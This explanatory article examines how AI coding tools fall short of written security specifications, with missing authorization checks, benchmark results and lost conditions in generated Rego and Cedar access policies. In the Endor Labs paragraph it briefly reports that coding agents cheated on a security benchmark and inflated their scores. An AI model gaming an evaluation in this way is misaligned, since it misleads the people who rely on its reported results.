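# How faithfully AI coding tools implement security specifications

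## What does it mean for code to be faithful to a security specification?

AI coding tools are language models that write or change program code. Engineers call a tool a coding agent if it also runs commands and tests by itself. Many developers still type a short request and get back a function, but teams now also give the tool whole documents to turn into a working system, such as user stories, interface descriptions, access policies and protocol standards. Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues observe in *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) that such documents usually describe functionality in detail, down to the status codes, but often leave security requirements vague or implicit.

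A security specification is a text or formal document that sets out what a system must permit, refuse and check. Code is faithful to the specification when it enforces those rules. The fidelity gap is the difference between the rules the specification requires and the rules the code enforces. This gap can be hard to notice because a program that fails to refuse something still works for everyone who uses it as intended.

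### What a security specification contains

The specification for an online tennis court booking service, the kind of application that Grynets and colleagues used in their study, will contain permissions (a customer may create and cancel bookings) and prohibitions (a person whose account an administrator has deactivated may not log in). It will also need invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state and on every path through the program. For example, the service must always have at least one administrator, and a booking must keep the price at which the customer made it. Edge cases arise where rules overlap or no rule applies. May a manager cancel a customer's booking on any court, only on the courts that manager runs, or not at all? Can anyone reopen a booking that has ended?

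The answers to these last questions depend on the business, so no general security standard can contain them. Grynets and colleagues make this point about the Application Security Verification Standard, a widely used public list of security requirements. It covers logins, access control and input checks in general terms, but it does not specify, for example, who manages which tennis court.

Many of the rules concern authorization, which means deciding whether an identified user or program may perform an action. Authentication only establishes who is asking. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a developer guide from a non-profit software security foundation, says to keep the two separate because a logged-in user is often not allowed to use every resource or perform every action in the system. Some authorization rules depend only on the user's role, such as customer or administrator. An ownership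 rule depends on the user's relation to a particular object. For example, the author of a post may edit it, but other authors may not. Roles cannot express this rule because all the authors have the same role.

A specification also needs a default for requests that none of its rules cover, and OWASP recommends refusing them. If the specification doesn't set one, the program will still permit or refuse these requests, so whoever writes the code chooses the default, perhaps without noticing.

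Protocol standards have a more formal vocabulary. The sentences in a standard that bind implementers are its normative requirements, and authors usually mark them with a few fixed words. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined these words for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many of the internet's protocols in a numbered series called RFCs:

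- MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition.
- SHOULD allows an implementer to depart from the requirement for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the full implications. SHOULD NOT works the same way for things to avoid.
- MAY marks an item as truly optional. It still creates a duty, since a program without the option has to work with programs that include it, and the reverse.

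Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that words such as "must" and "should" carry their defined meanings only in capitals. Leiba adds that specification writers do not have to use these keywords, and that "a lot of normative text does not use them and is still normative". Searching a standard for capitalised words will therefore produce an incomplete list of its requirements.

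An implementer can skip a SHOULD requirement and still follow the standard, but only after weighing the consequences. Skipping it by oversight may produce identical code, so a reviewer needs a record of the implementer's reasons to tell whether the code follows the standard.

Bradner also warned that the security effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle". He asked specification writers to explain those effects because most implementers had no part in the discussions that produced the text. An AI coding tool that receives only the finished standard is in a similar position.

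### One rule, two programs

Suppose the specification of the booking service contains the rule "a user may cancel only their own booking". A faithful program for cancelling could work like this:

```
to cancel a booking:
    if nobody is logged in, refuse
    if the logged-in user does not own the booking, refuse
    mark the booking as cancelled
```

A second program is one line shorter:

```
to cancel a booking:
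    if nobody is logged in, refuse
    mark the booking as cancelled
```

Both programs run and include a security check, but the second authenticates the user without making the authorization decision that the rule requires. Three tests with two customers, Ana and Ben, show how easy this difference is to miss.

| Test | Required outcome | Program that checks ownership | Program that checks only login |
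|---|---|---|---|
| Ana logs in and cancels her own booking | cancelled | passes | passes |
| A visitor who is not logged in tries to cancel Ana's booking | refused | passes | passes |
| Ben logs in and tries to cancel Ana's booking | refused | passes | fails |

The first is a functional test, which checks that the software does what it is supposed to do. The other two are negative tests, which check that the software refuses what it is supposed to refuse. As the second row shows, a negative test helps only if it targets the rule in question. Here that requires a second customer, whom a developer trying out the cancel button has no reason to create. The third test is also a conformance test, meaning that it follows from the wording of the rule rather than the details of either program, and so can be used on any booking system built to the same specification.

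The shorter program closely resembles an example in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry on missing authorization, describes a message board that correctly checks the user's name and password but then displays a private message without checking that it is addressed to that user. OWASP calls access to another user's resources an especially common weakness.

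Real systems are harder than this example because they usually offer several ways to do the same thing. Customers may be able to cancel on a web page, in a phone app and through a function that changes many bookings at once. The ownership rule is an invariant, so every route must check ownership. A program that checks it correctly on the web page still breaks the rule if the phone app skips the check. OWASP warns that a single missed check can expose a resource.

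### How a rule goes missing

In the simplest case, nobody wrote the rule down. In an example from Grynets and colleagues, a specification lets users create, update and cancel bookings but doesn't say whether one user may change another's. A human developer would probably guess the answer. An AI coding tool may guess it too, since ownership checks are common in the code it learned from, but Grynets and colleagues regard this as unstable because the result depends on the training data, the wording of the prompt and any other material the tool retrieves. A rule that exists only in a document the tool never received falls into the same category.

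In other cases, the specification contains the rule but the tool omits it. The resulting program can be identical to the login-only one, so the code alone doesn't show whether the rule was missing from the specification or left out later. To find out, one needs the specification and a record of what the tool received.

Finally, the tool may implement a written rule wrongly. MITRE's *CWE-863*, the entry on incorrect authorization, gives the example of a medical-records program that checks the user's role before showing a patient's history, but reads the role from a file that the user controls. The check omits the requirement that the role come from a source the user cannot change. Code is also unfaithful if it is stricter than the specification. For example, it may refuse to let administrators cancel a booking when the specification allows them to cancel any booking, although a functional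 test will usually find this error quickly.

MITRE traces incorrect authorization to the implementation and missing authorization to an omission in the architecture or design. This division only partly fits AI coding tools, because a tool can leave out a rule when writing code even if the design included it.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, distinguishes between specification failures and capability failures, a distinction that fits these tools better. In a specification failure, nobody told the tool that the system needed a certain security property, and the tool did not infer it. In a capability failure, the tool had the requirement but did not implement it correctly. Unwritten rules lead to specification failures, while dropped and botched rules both count as capability failures. Adding a sentence to the specification may fix a specification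 failure, but it will do little for a capability failure because the tool already had the requirement.

Farinha introduced the distinction because of how researchers usually test AI-written code. They give the tool a functional task without security requirements and then score the result with tests the tool never sees. A low score may mean that the tool writes insecure code, but it may equally mean that the tool did not guess which properties the tests would check. Readers tend to take it as proof of insecure code.

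The line between capability failure and specification failure is not always sharp. Farinha describes a capability failure as something the model *could not* do, but one bad result shows only that the model *did not* do it, and the same model might include the rule on the next attempt. Vague requirements also blur the line. Grynets and colleagues consider the sentence "The system must prevent unauthorized access" too weak to guide a machine. Their replacement forbids a regular user to read, update or delete someone else's resource, with exceptions for an administrator role and explicitly delegated permission. If a tool receives only the vague sentence and produces the login-only program, specification failure seems the better description. The sentence formally covers ownership, but it does not define who is authorized, which is what the code has to decide.

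A program can also fail a test for reasons other than a security flaw. Farinha found that a program requiring passwords of at least eight characters failed functional tests that used a five-character password. The task had set no minimum length, and the tests wrongly assumed that the program would accept five characters.

### Counting weaknesses and counting requirements

Most security evaluations of code look for known types of weakness and count how many turn up. A conformance measure reports the share of a specification's requirements that the code satisfies. The results can differ widely. A search for common input-handling flaws may find nothing wrong with the login-only program. Even a search for missing authorization is difficult, because some functions are rightly open to everyone, and MITRE notes that automated tools may raise false alarms about them. Code that displays any message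 to any user is correct for a public message board but flawed for a private one, so a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether it is right.

According to Farinha, a test that finds no weakness is necessary but not sufficient evidence of security. BaxBench, a benchmark in which AI tools write the server side of web applications, runs one to four security tests per application and covers 13 types of weakness in all, though an application may have dozens of requirements. Farinha's catalogue supplied 41 requirements for one BaxBench task, but none concerned text-matching patterns that take extremely long to evaluate. The program that a Claude Opus model then wrote failed a test for that weakness. A perfect conformance score would therefore have shown only that the program met the listed requirements, not that it was safe.

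Grynets and colleagues propose a simple formula for conformance, which they call security requirement preservation:

**preservation = number of requirements implemented ÷ number of requirements specified**

Suppose the specification of the booking service lists eight security requirements and the code enforces six of them. Preservation is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the loss rate is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If a scan for common weaknesses finds nothing in the same code, its vulnerability count is zero, which is consistent with a loss rate of 0.25.

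The formula gives every requirement the same weight. The score would be 0.75 whether the two missing rules were the ownership rule and the protection of the last administrator or two minor rules about the format of error messages. Someone also has to decide how to count a rule that the code enforces on the web page but not in the phone app. If the rule is an invariant, it should count as not implemented.

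A more serious limit is that the ratio counts only the requirements in the specification. If nobody wrote a rule about who can cancel a booking, a program can score 1.0 while letting any customer cancel any booking. The ratio therefore detects capability failures but misses specification failures. Grynets and colleagues define a companion ratio, security knowledge coverage, as the share of the required security knowledge contained in the security model written before the code. If the booking service needs ten rules, and the model and the specification drawn from it contain eight, coverage is 0.8. If the code implements six of those eight, the program enforces 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the needed rules. The difficulty in measuring coverage is knowing how many rules the service needs.

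Grynets and colleagues define both ratios but do not compute them. The preservation ratio requires linking each requirement to the code that implements it, but they tested their generated programs from the outside and sorted the failures into categories such as business logic and input validation. Farinha proposes a similar measure, the share of *applicable* requirements that the code satisfies, and also leaves the evaluator that would compute it to later work.

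## How insecure is AI-written code when nobody states the security rules?

Most published figures on the security of AI-written code come from tests that described features to the tool but gave no security requirements, or from finished projects whose original requests are mostly unknown. These figures give the base rate of flaws when people leave security to the tool. They range from 12% of files to 91% of applications, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted.

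### Set tasks with automatic scoring

BaxBench, the benchmark that Farinha used, asks a model for a web application's complete backend, or server side. Vero, Mündler and colleagues presented it in *BaxBench* (2025). It has 28 scenarios, each in 14 combinations of programming language and framework, which makes 392 tasks. Each task has four steps:

1. The model receives an interface description, which lists the requests the application must accept and the responses it must return. The baseline prompt contains no security reminder.
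2. The model writes the application, and the benchmark starts it in an isolated environment.
3. Functional tests check that the application behaves as described.
4. Real attacks run against the application, each aimed at one or more known weaknesses.

The benchmark reports the share of applications that behave as described ("correct") and the share that also resist the attacks ("correct and secure"). A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw because it works against a running program.

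In the original *BaxBench* results, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct applications in 62% of tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct applications. Scores have since risen. On the public leaderboard, as Farinha read it in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 without a security reminder wrote correct applications in 86.2% of tasks and applications that were both correct and secure in 56.1%. By those figures, attacks still succeeded against about 35% of its correct applications.

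Farinha also ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, as a coding agent on the 28 scenarios in two Python frameworks. Without security requirements, it wrote 23 working applications in the first framework, 16 of which withstood the attacks, and 24 in the second, 18 of which withstood them. The samples are small, with one attempt per task. The scoring is also a little generous, because an application counts as secure even if some attacks could not finish. Some security tests did not finish for 11 of the 56 applications.

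Security scores are lower on the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, in which the security company Endor Labs tests coding agents on patching existing software. On a version of the leaderboard with entries from April 2026, the best functional score was 84.9%, and the best security score was 24.0%, achieved by GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor. In a later update, Endor Labs reported a security score of 29% for Claude Fable 5 in the same editor. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 82.6% for function and 19.6% for security. Endor Labs re-scored some entries after finding that faults in its scoring and cheating by the agents had inflated the results, but the gap between function and security remained.

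Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers a much narrower task. The model is given a comment describing a function and must complete the function, which can be done securely or insecurely. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weakness types. Three of the weaknesses occur when a program fails to neutralise user input before it reaches a database command (SQL injection), a web page (cross-site scripting) or a log file (log injection). The fourth is the use of weak cryptographic algorithms. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for the flaw without running it.

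Across more than 150 models, 55% of the completions passed. The newest came from OpenAI (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3) and Anthropic (Claude 4.5 and Claude 4.6). Pass rates differed enormously by weakness type:

| Weakness type | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptographic algorithms | 86% |
| SQL injection | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 13% |

Each type has 20 tasks, so these four figures should average to the overall rate of 55%. They average 49%, and Veracode does not explain the difference. The breakdown may cover a different set of models.

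According to Veracode, the security pass rate has stayed between 45% and 55% since 2023, while the share of code with correct syntax has climbed from about 50% to 95%. The company concludes that new models have brought no real gain in security, but in its own data, GPT-5 models with extended reasoning passed 70% to 72% of the time.

Veracode also claims that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities, but its test doesn't support a claim that broad. Every task in the test has a known insecure solution, while much ordinary code offers no opportunity for one. Veracode sells code scanning, and it chose the tasks, scored the code with its own product and recommended mandatory scanning. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but replication by a group with no commercial interest in the results would strengthen them.

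### Flaws in whole applications

Vibe coding means building an application by describing it to an AI tool in ordinary language, with little human review of the code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for flaws in applications that people had built this way and put online.

The researchers began with 74,800 public code repositories containing traces of two popular AI coding tools, Claude Code and Lovable. Removing very small or very large projects, tutorials and projects with almost no documentation left 38,078. They then kept only projects in which an AI tool had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, almost all of them web applications. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 from the 984 web applications that were running at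 a public address.

Two AI auditing agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every application in the sample and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Removing the many duplicates and anything an AI tool had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Finally, two of the authors reviewed each remaining candidate separately and kept it only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186 flaws.

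Two outside security researchers checked for missed flaws by auditing 20 of the projects without seeing the results, and found none. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of all flaws as critical or high in severity. The largest category was broken access control, with 339 flaws (28.6%) across 64% of the applications. The researchers attribute these flaws to missing or incomplete authorization checks. More than three quarters of them were in backend code, where a program has to enforce its access rules.

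The 90% threshold excludes projects with substantial human work, so these results do not apply to professional teams that review what the tool writes. The study also names the tools used to build the applications but not the model versions, some of which were probably old by the time of the audit.

Deng and colleagues tested newer models in a separate experiment. They selected 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature in a short request that did not mention security. The same or a similar flaw came back in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%) with GPT-5.6 Terra, 39.5% of runs with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, and 26.2% with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not estimates for new code in general, because every task had already led to a flaw once.

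Xint, a scanning service from the security firm Theori, compared several ways of building software in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*. It scanned 28 applications:

- **Built from a detailed specification:** Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a service that shortens web addresses.
- **Built from one line:** the same three models, along with GPT-5.5 and Codex 5.3, wrote a message board after a request for "a simple board", with no security guidance.
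- **Rewritten from an older program:** an AI tool rebuilt Gnuboard, a widely used message board, with the aim of making it more secure. This group contains a single application.

The 27 specification-built and one-line applications had 196 flaws in total, or about seven each. The rewritten message board alone had 238. Xint does not give separate totals for the first two groups, so we cannot tell from its figures whether the careful specification helped.

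Authorization flaws made up 11% of all flaws in the 27 small new applications (22 of 196) and 28% in the large rewritten one (66 of 238). In the small applications, the models consistently added simple ownership checks, such as stopping one user from editing another's post. The large application failed to enforce finer rules. In Xint's example, a user who manages one board can also edit a board they do not manage. A rule about which manager runs which tennis court is of the same kind.

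Xint attributes this to size, because a large program has to apply the rule in hundreds of places. That is plausible, but the rewritten application also differs from the others in its history, its framework and the task the tool was given.

The counts warrant some caution. Xint says in one place that it proved all 434 flaws exploitable, but in another that they are "not exploit-proven" and rest on source-code checks. It also sells scanning and recommends its own product in the same document.

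### Why the rates disagree

Studies of smaller pieces of code produce much lower figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files in public repositories that developers had attributed to AI tools and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that AI agents had submitted and nobody had discussed. Of these, 98.5% left the project's number of vulnerabilities unchanged.

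| Source | What it counts | How it finds flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BaxBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 | working backend applications | attacks on the running program | 35% broken |
| Veracode | completed functions | its own scanner | 45% flawed |
| Deng and colleagues | deployed applications | AI audits, probes and human review | 91% with a flaw |
| *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* | flaws in 27 new applications | its own scanner, then checks | about 7 per application |
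| *Securing AI-Generated Code* | files in public repositories | detectable known weaknesses | 12.1% flawed |
| *The Quiet Contributions* | proposed changes | change in number of vulnerabilities | 98.5% no net change |

A larger unit of code is more likely to contain at least one flaw. If 12.1% of files were flawed and flaws occurred independently, an application with 20 files would have a 92% chance of containing at least one flawed file (1 − 0.879²⁰ ≈ 0.92). Real flaws are not independent, but the calculation shows that rates of 12% and 91% are compatible with code of similar quality.

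The same effect appears within a single experiment. Farinha gave 59 Python tasks from another benchmark, DualGauge, to Claude Opus 4.7 without security requirements. The code passed 77.4% of the security tests, but it passed every security test for only 44.1% of the tasks.

Results also depend on the task and the evaluator. Models failed 85% of Veracode's cross-site scripting tasks, yet Xint reports that injection flaws, a group that includes cross-site scripting, "barely showed up" in its new applications. One possible reason is that a model writing a whole application can choose a framework that neutralises user input automatically, whereas a model completing a single function has to work with the code around it. However, Deng and colleagues found injection flaws in 54% of their new applications. The studies also used different models and different methods for deciding what counts as a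 flaw.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, directly measured how surrounding code influences what coding agents write, and they included some of the newest models with published results. They removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once existed, then asked agents to replace it from a short description that did not mention the flaw. They tested two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere was safe and one where it was unsafe. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and the original flaw did not return.

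GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the surrounding code was safe and 42% when it was unsafe. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap between the two conditions was 35 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for new backend applications, where the agents did not need the neighbouring code. Insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure code raised it by 4.4. A model's base rate therefore depends partly on the project used to measure it.

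Whether a flaw appears also depends partly on chance. Deng and colleagues ran every combination of task and settings three times, and in 22% of cases the flaw came back in some runs but not others. Wording matters too, since even a one-sentence security reminder raises BaxBench scores.

Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies and found little agreement on terms, assumptions about attackers or evaluation methods. They call for shared benchmarks.

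### Comparisons with human-written code

A flaw rate for AI tools does not show whether people would have done better on the same task. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI code in Python, Java and C, notes that security benchmarks typically have no matching human-written code. Xint's report also lacks human-written code for comparison, although it opens with the heading "AI Code Is More Insecure".

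*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes three older experiments with developers that reached different conclusions. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, but their tasks involved only low-level C programming. Asare and colleagues compared code written entirely by a model with human code and found the two largely similar, with small variations between weakness types. All three used early assistants, so they are weak evidence about current coding agents.

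*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared probable AI code from real projects with matched human-written code and found security differences that depended on the programming language. People had chosen to include this code in their projects, so the comparison leaves out any code they rejected.

Deng and colleagues list OWASP's figures for web applications in general alongside their own. Broken access control affected 64% of the vibe-coded applications and 3.74% of the applications in OWASP's data. Deng and colleagues warn that the two datasets differ greatly in scope and method, and a thorough audit will find flaws that a routine test misses, so the figures don't show that vibe coding makes the problem 17 times more common.

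The evidence supports the claim that AI tools often write insecure code when nobody mentions security, but it does not establish that current tools do worse than people given the same request.

### Why none of these is a fidelity rate

Most of the code behind these base rates had no written security rules to be measured against. A 56% score on BaxBench therefore doesn't mean that a model's code met 56% of the security requirements. Veracode's scan could also pass the login-only booking program, because none of the four weakness types it checks for concerns authorization.

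Deng and colleagues traced each flaw to a cause, and the results show how much the two measures can differ. In 658 of the 1,186 cases (55.5%), the code broke a rule that was necessary for safety but that the user had not stated, such as checking permissions on the server. In Farinha's terms these are mostly specification failures, and they would not lower a score that covers only written requirements. Another 110 flaws (9.3%) arose because the tool applied a protection in one part of the application but not in others. These are closer to a fidelity gap, since the project already contained the rule. In nine cases, the code was insecure because it faithfully followed unsafe instructions.

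Ong and Vikati (2026), of the benchmarking group Amplifying, came closer to measuring fidelity by testing stated requirements separately from unstated ones. They wrote 25 tests for requirements that the coding agent had received, such as refusing an ordinary user's request for the administrators' list of users, and eight for protections that nobody had requested. On the stated requirements, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 passed 84.7% of the tests and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 passed 83.3%. Scores differed more between frameworks than between agents, at 92% to 96% in one framework and 73% to 75% in the other. The experiment covered only 12 sessions, six for each agent.

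## When an access rule is written down, how often does the code lose part of it?

Researchers can measure the gap between a specification and its code more directly with access policies than with whole applications. They can give an AI coding tool one written rule, such as "patients may view their own prescriptions", and check whether the code implements every part of it. If the code lets patients view each other's prescriptions, the tool left out a restriction that the rule stated.

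Current models nearly always write policies that run. But in the strictest tests of 2026, between a third and two thirds of the policies models wrote from a single request got at least one access decision wrong.

### Access rules as code

Policy-as-code means writing access rules in a dedicated language and leaving the decisions to a separate engine. When a user tries to do something, the application describes the request to the engine, which answers according to the rules. Most of the recent studies use one of two languages: Rego, which belongs to the widely used engine Open Policy Agent, or Cedar. In Rego, the rule that customers may cancel only their own bookings takes a few lines:

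```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "cancel"
    input.resource.type == "booking"
    input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

A request must meet every condition between the braces. Without the last condition, the policy would still run, but it would let anyone cancel any booking.

The line at the top makes this a default-deny policy, which refuses every request that no rule allows. Without that line, the engine would respond to such a request by returning "undefined", which is neither a yes nor a no.

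### A single prompt against a pipeline

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested how well a model turns plain-language rules into Rego. The rules came from ACRE, a public dataset of 485 access control statements. The test used the 372 statements annotated with who may act, what they may do and on which resource.

They compared two methods, both using Anthropic's Claude in a version they do not name. One was a single prompt that asked for valid Rego with default-deny and for the original meaning "as closely as possible". The other was a pipeline that breaks each statement into parts, writes the Rego and then checks it. A policy counted as correct only if it met four conditions:

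1. It compiled.
2. It passed Regal, a tool that checks Rego code for style and common mistakes.
3. It allowed a request that it should allow (a functional test).
4. It refused a request that it should refuse (a negative test).

| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that led to any Rego | 77 of 372 (20.7%) | 206 of 372 (55.4%) |
| Correct policies, as a share of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
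| Correct policies, among the 77 that both methods translated | 74.0% | 90.9% |

The pipeline produced 3.3 times as many correct policies, mostly because it wrote a Rego policy for 2.7 times as many statements. The policies it wrote were also about 1.2 times as likely to be correct.

The single prompt yielded no Rego for 295 statements. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy count these as rejections and do not explain why a model told to return only code so often returned none. The result is unusual because newer models in similar tests almost always return a valid policy. The pipeline rejected 166 statements for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the annotations had identified all three in each. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, an earlier report on the same tool, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) reported that the pipeline accepted 389 of the 485 original statements.

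A rejected statement is easier to notice than a rule that loses a part. An administrator can see that the statement produced no policy, and under default-deny the missing permission locks people out, which they will probably report. A policy that lacks one condition looks finished. The 77 statements that both methods translated are therefore the better evidence on lost conditions. Even for those, the 74% is not a fidelity rate, because twelve of the single-prompt policies failed the Regal check, which doesn't test whether the right people get access.

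### Four ways to lose part of a rule

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four recurring errors that neither a compiler nor a syntax check will catch.

The model may omit a denial. Suppose the text says that nurses may not change prescriptions, and the model writes only the default-deny line. On its own, this policy refuses nurses because it refuses everyone. But if another rule lets all clinical staff change prescriptions, nurses can change them too, because nothing in the code specifically denies them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy write that such a policy "enforces nothing", which is too strong for a policy used alone but a fair warning about one used with others.

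Dropping a qualifier makes a permission too broad. If a rule lets managers approve expenses "for their team" and the code omits that limit, any manager can approve anyone's expenses.

The code can also turn a rule about a particular person into a rule about a role. For example, if the rule gives access to "the assigned nurse" but the code checks only that the user's role is nurse, every nurse in the hospital gains access.

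Finally, the application may treat an undefined result as permission. This can happen when the policy has no default-deny line and the application blocks only explicit refusals, so whether access leaks depends on both the policy and the application.

The study measured some of these errors on the 77 statements. Status conditions depend on the state of a resource, as in a rule that covers only pending orders.

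| What the policy needed | Statements | Present with single prompt | Present with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active denial rule | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| An ownership condition | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A status condition | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| A correct default | 77 | 77 | 75 |

The paper's abstract gives the results for the three small groups only as percentages. For example, ownership conditions were correct in 100% of cases with the pipeline and 40% without it. This group has only five statements, so one different outcome would change either figure by 20 percentage points. The single prompt lost the ownership condition in three of the five, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 15% to 95%. Even the pipeline's perfect score is compatible with it keeping only half of such conditions in the long run.

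The results from these small groups are more convincing when combined. The single prompt kept the required element in 10 of 22 cases and the pipeline kept it in 21 of 22, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The study therefore supports the claim that a single prompt to this model lost more denials and conditions than the pipeline did, but it can't show that AI tools in general drop 60% of ownership rules.

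There is less evidence for the other two errors. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy did not count how often a rule for a named person became a rule for a whole role. The undefined result never occurred with the single prompt, which explicitly asked for default-deny. Two pipeline policies lacked a correct default and two failed to compile, but these may be the same two policies.

### Inside the pipeline

The pipeline combines calls to the model with ordinary deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input:

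1. The model decides whether a text states an access rule, works out what its pronouns refer to, and splits compound sentences. For example, a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two rules.
2. The model extracts six parts from each rule: the decision (allow or deny), subject, action, resource, condition and purpose.
3. A validation step compares these parts with the organisation's list of valid values, and stops if the subject, action or resource is missing.
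4. The model writes the Rego from the extracted parts. It also receives the list of valid values, so that it doesn't invent attributes.
5. Ordinary code merges rules that differ in only one value, such as a rule for nurses and an identical rule for doctors.
6. The compiler and Regal, both ordinary programs, check the result. Any errors go back to the model for correction, up to three times.
7. Ordinary code looks for ownership wording ("their own records") and status wording ("pending") in the original sentence. If the Rego lacks a matching condition, the model receives an error message that names it.
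8. The model proposes test requests, and ordinary code repairs them before the engine runs them.

After generation, ordinary code compares the Rego with the original sentence only when it searches for ownership and status wording. These two types of condition have perfect scores because the pipeline sends back any policy missing such a condition, and the evaluation then counts whether the condition is present. The scores show that the check works for the phrases it recognises. It does not yet cover phrases such as "during business hours", which Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to add, so a condition of that kind can still be lost when the model extracts the parts.

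The paper attributes the improvement to breaking rules into parts and validating them against the organisation's list. But the pipeline also added error messages, repeated attempts and the wording checks, and the experiment did not test these changes separately. It therefore doesn't show how much breaking rules into parts contributes by itself.

### Passing tests is not the same as matching the intent

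The pipeline's tests depend on its own interpretation of the rule, because the model writes them from the parts it extracted. Ordinary code then reads the finished Rego policy and adds whatever a functional test needs to satisfy every condition in the policy.

Suppose the code for the rule "patients may view their own prescriptions" leaves out "own". The functional test passes because the policy lets a patient view a prescription. The negative test has to violate a condition that is still in the code, perhaps by having a visitor make the request, and the policy correctly refuses. Neither test checks whether a patient can view someone else's prescription.

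Four of the study's single-prompt policies lacked a required status condition, but only three of all 77 policies failed their negative test, so at least one policy with a missing condition must have passed its test.

The pass rate also depends on how the tests are generated. In the earlier report, 82.2% of the policies that compiled passed a functional test when a model wrote the tests, and 62.1% passed when fixed rules generated them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blamed most of the failures on the tests rather than the Rego. They also acknowledge that "correct" in the later study means only that a policy passed the four checks, not that it is equivalent to what its author intended.

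Using a different model to write the tests removes part of the circularity. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write policies, and GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 to write the tests. The system inferred each policy from the code, comments and documentation of one of 228 public software projects, not from a single written rule. After repairs, at least 99% of the policies were valid in each language, but they agreed with the tests on only 76% to 80% of requests in Rego and 82% to 87% in Cedar. They agreed on at least 98% in OpenFGA, a language that derives access from relationships between users and objects.

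Some of the tests were wrong, but human reviewers confirmed between 91.5% and 96.9% of a sample of 390, so bad tests are unlikely to account for all of the disagreement in Rego. Mostofa and colleagues also warn that agreement can mislead, because both models worked from the same evidence and could misread it in the same way.

### Checking every possible request

The designers of Cedar kept the language simple enough for a solver to compare two policies over all possible requests, which no set of tests can do. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) used this in *AutoCedar* to judge generated policies more strictly. They built 200 cases, each with a plain-language requirement, a reference policy and a schema listing the types of user, resource and action that a policy can mention. They counted a generated policy as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as the reference.

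Given the requirement and the schema, GPT-6-Luna met that standard in 132 cases (66%). AutoCedar, the researchers' own system, used the same model and met it in 178 (89%). AutoCedar turns the requirement into small statements that a reviewer (a person or another model) approves one at a time. It then builds a formal target from them and has the solver check each draft policy against it.

AutoCedar did not finish three of the cases. In the other 19 failures, the solver correctly verified that the policy satisfied its target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, the target required access that the reference policy denied.

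A rule can also lose meaning before anyone writes a policy. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician shares an album through an app, and the written rule lets band members download any track. If the schema records "band member" as a role, members of any band can download the album. A better schema links each track to its album, the album to its band and the band to its members. No later check can catch the mistake, because every check is written in the schema's terms.

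This problem was severe when GPT-6-Luna also had to write the schema. The test used 316 access requests from real requirements documents for course registration, conference management and health records. Direct generation produced schemas that could express 253 of the requests, but its policies decided only 109 of those correctly (43%). It did worst on health records, with 51 of 189 correct, because its schema used generic resources and broad actions that omitted distinctions made in the text. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 requests, and its policies decided 268 of them correctly.

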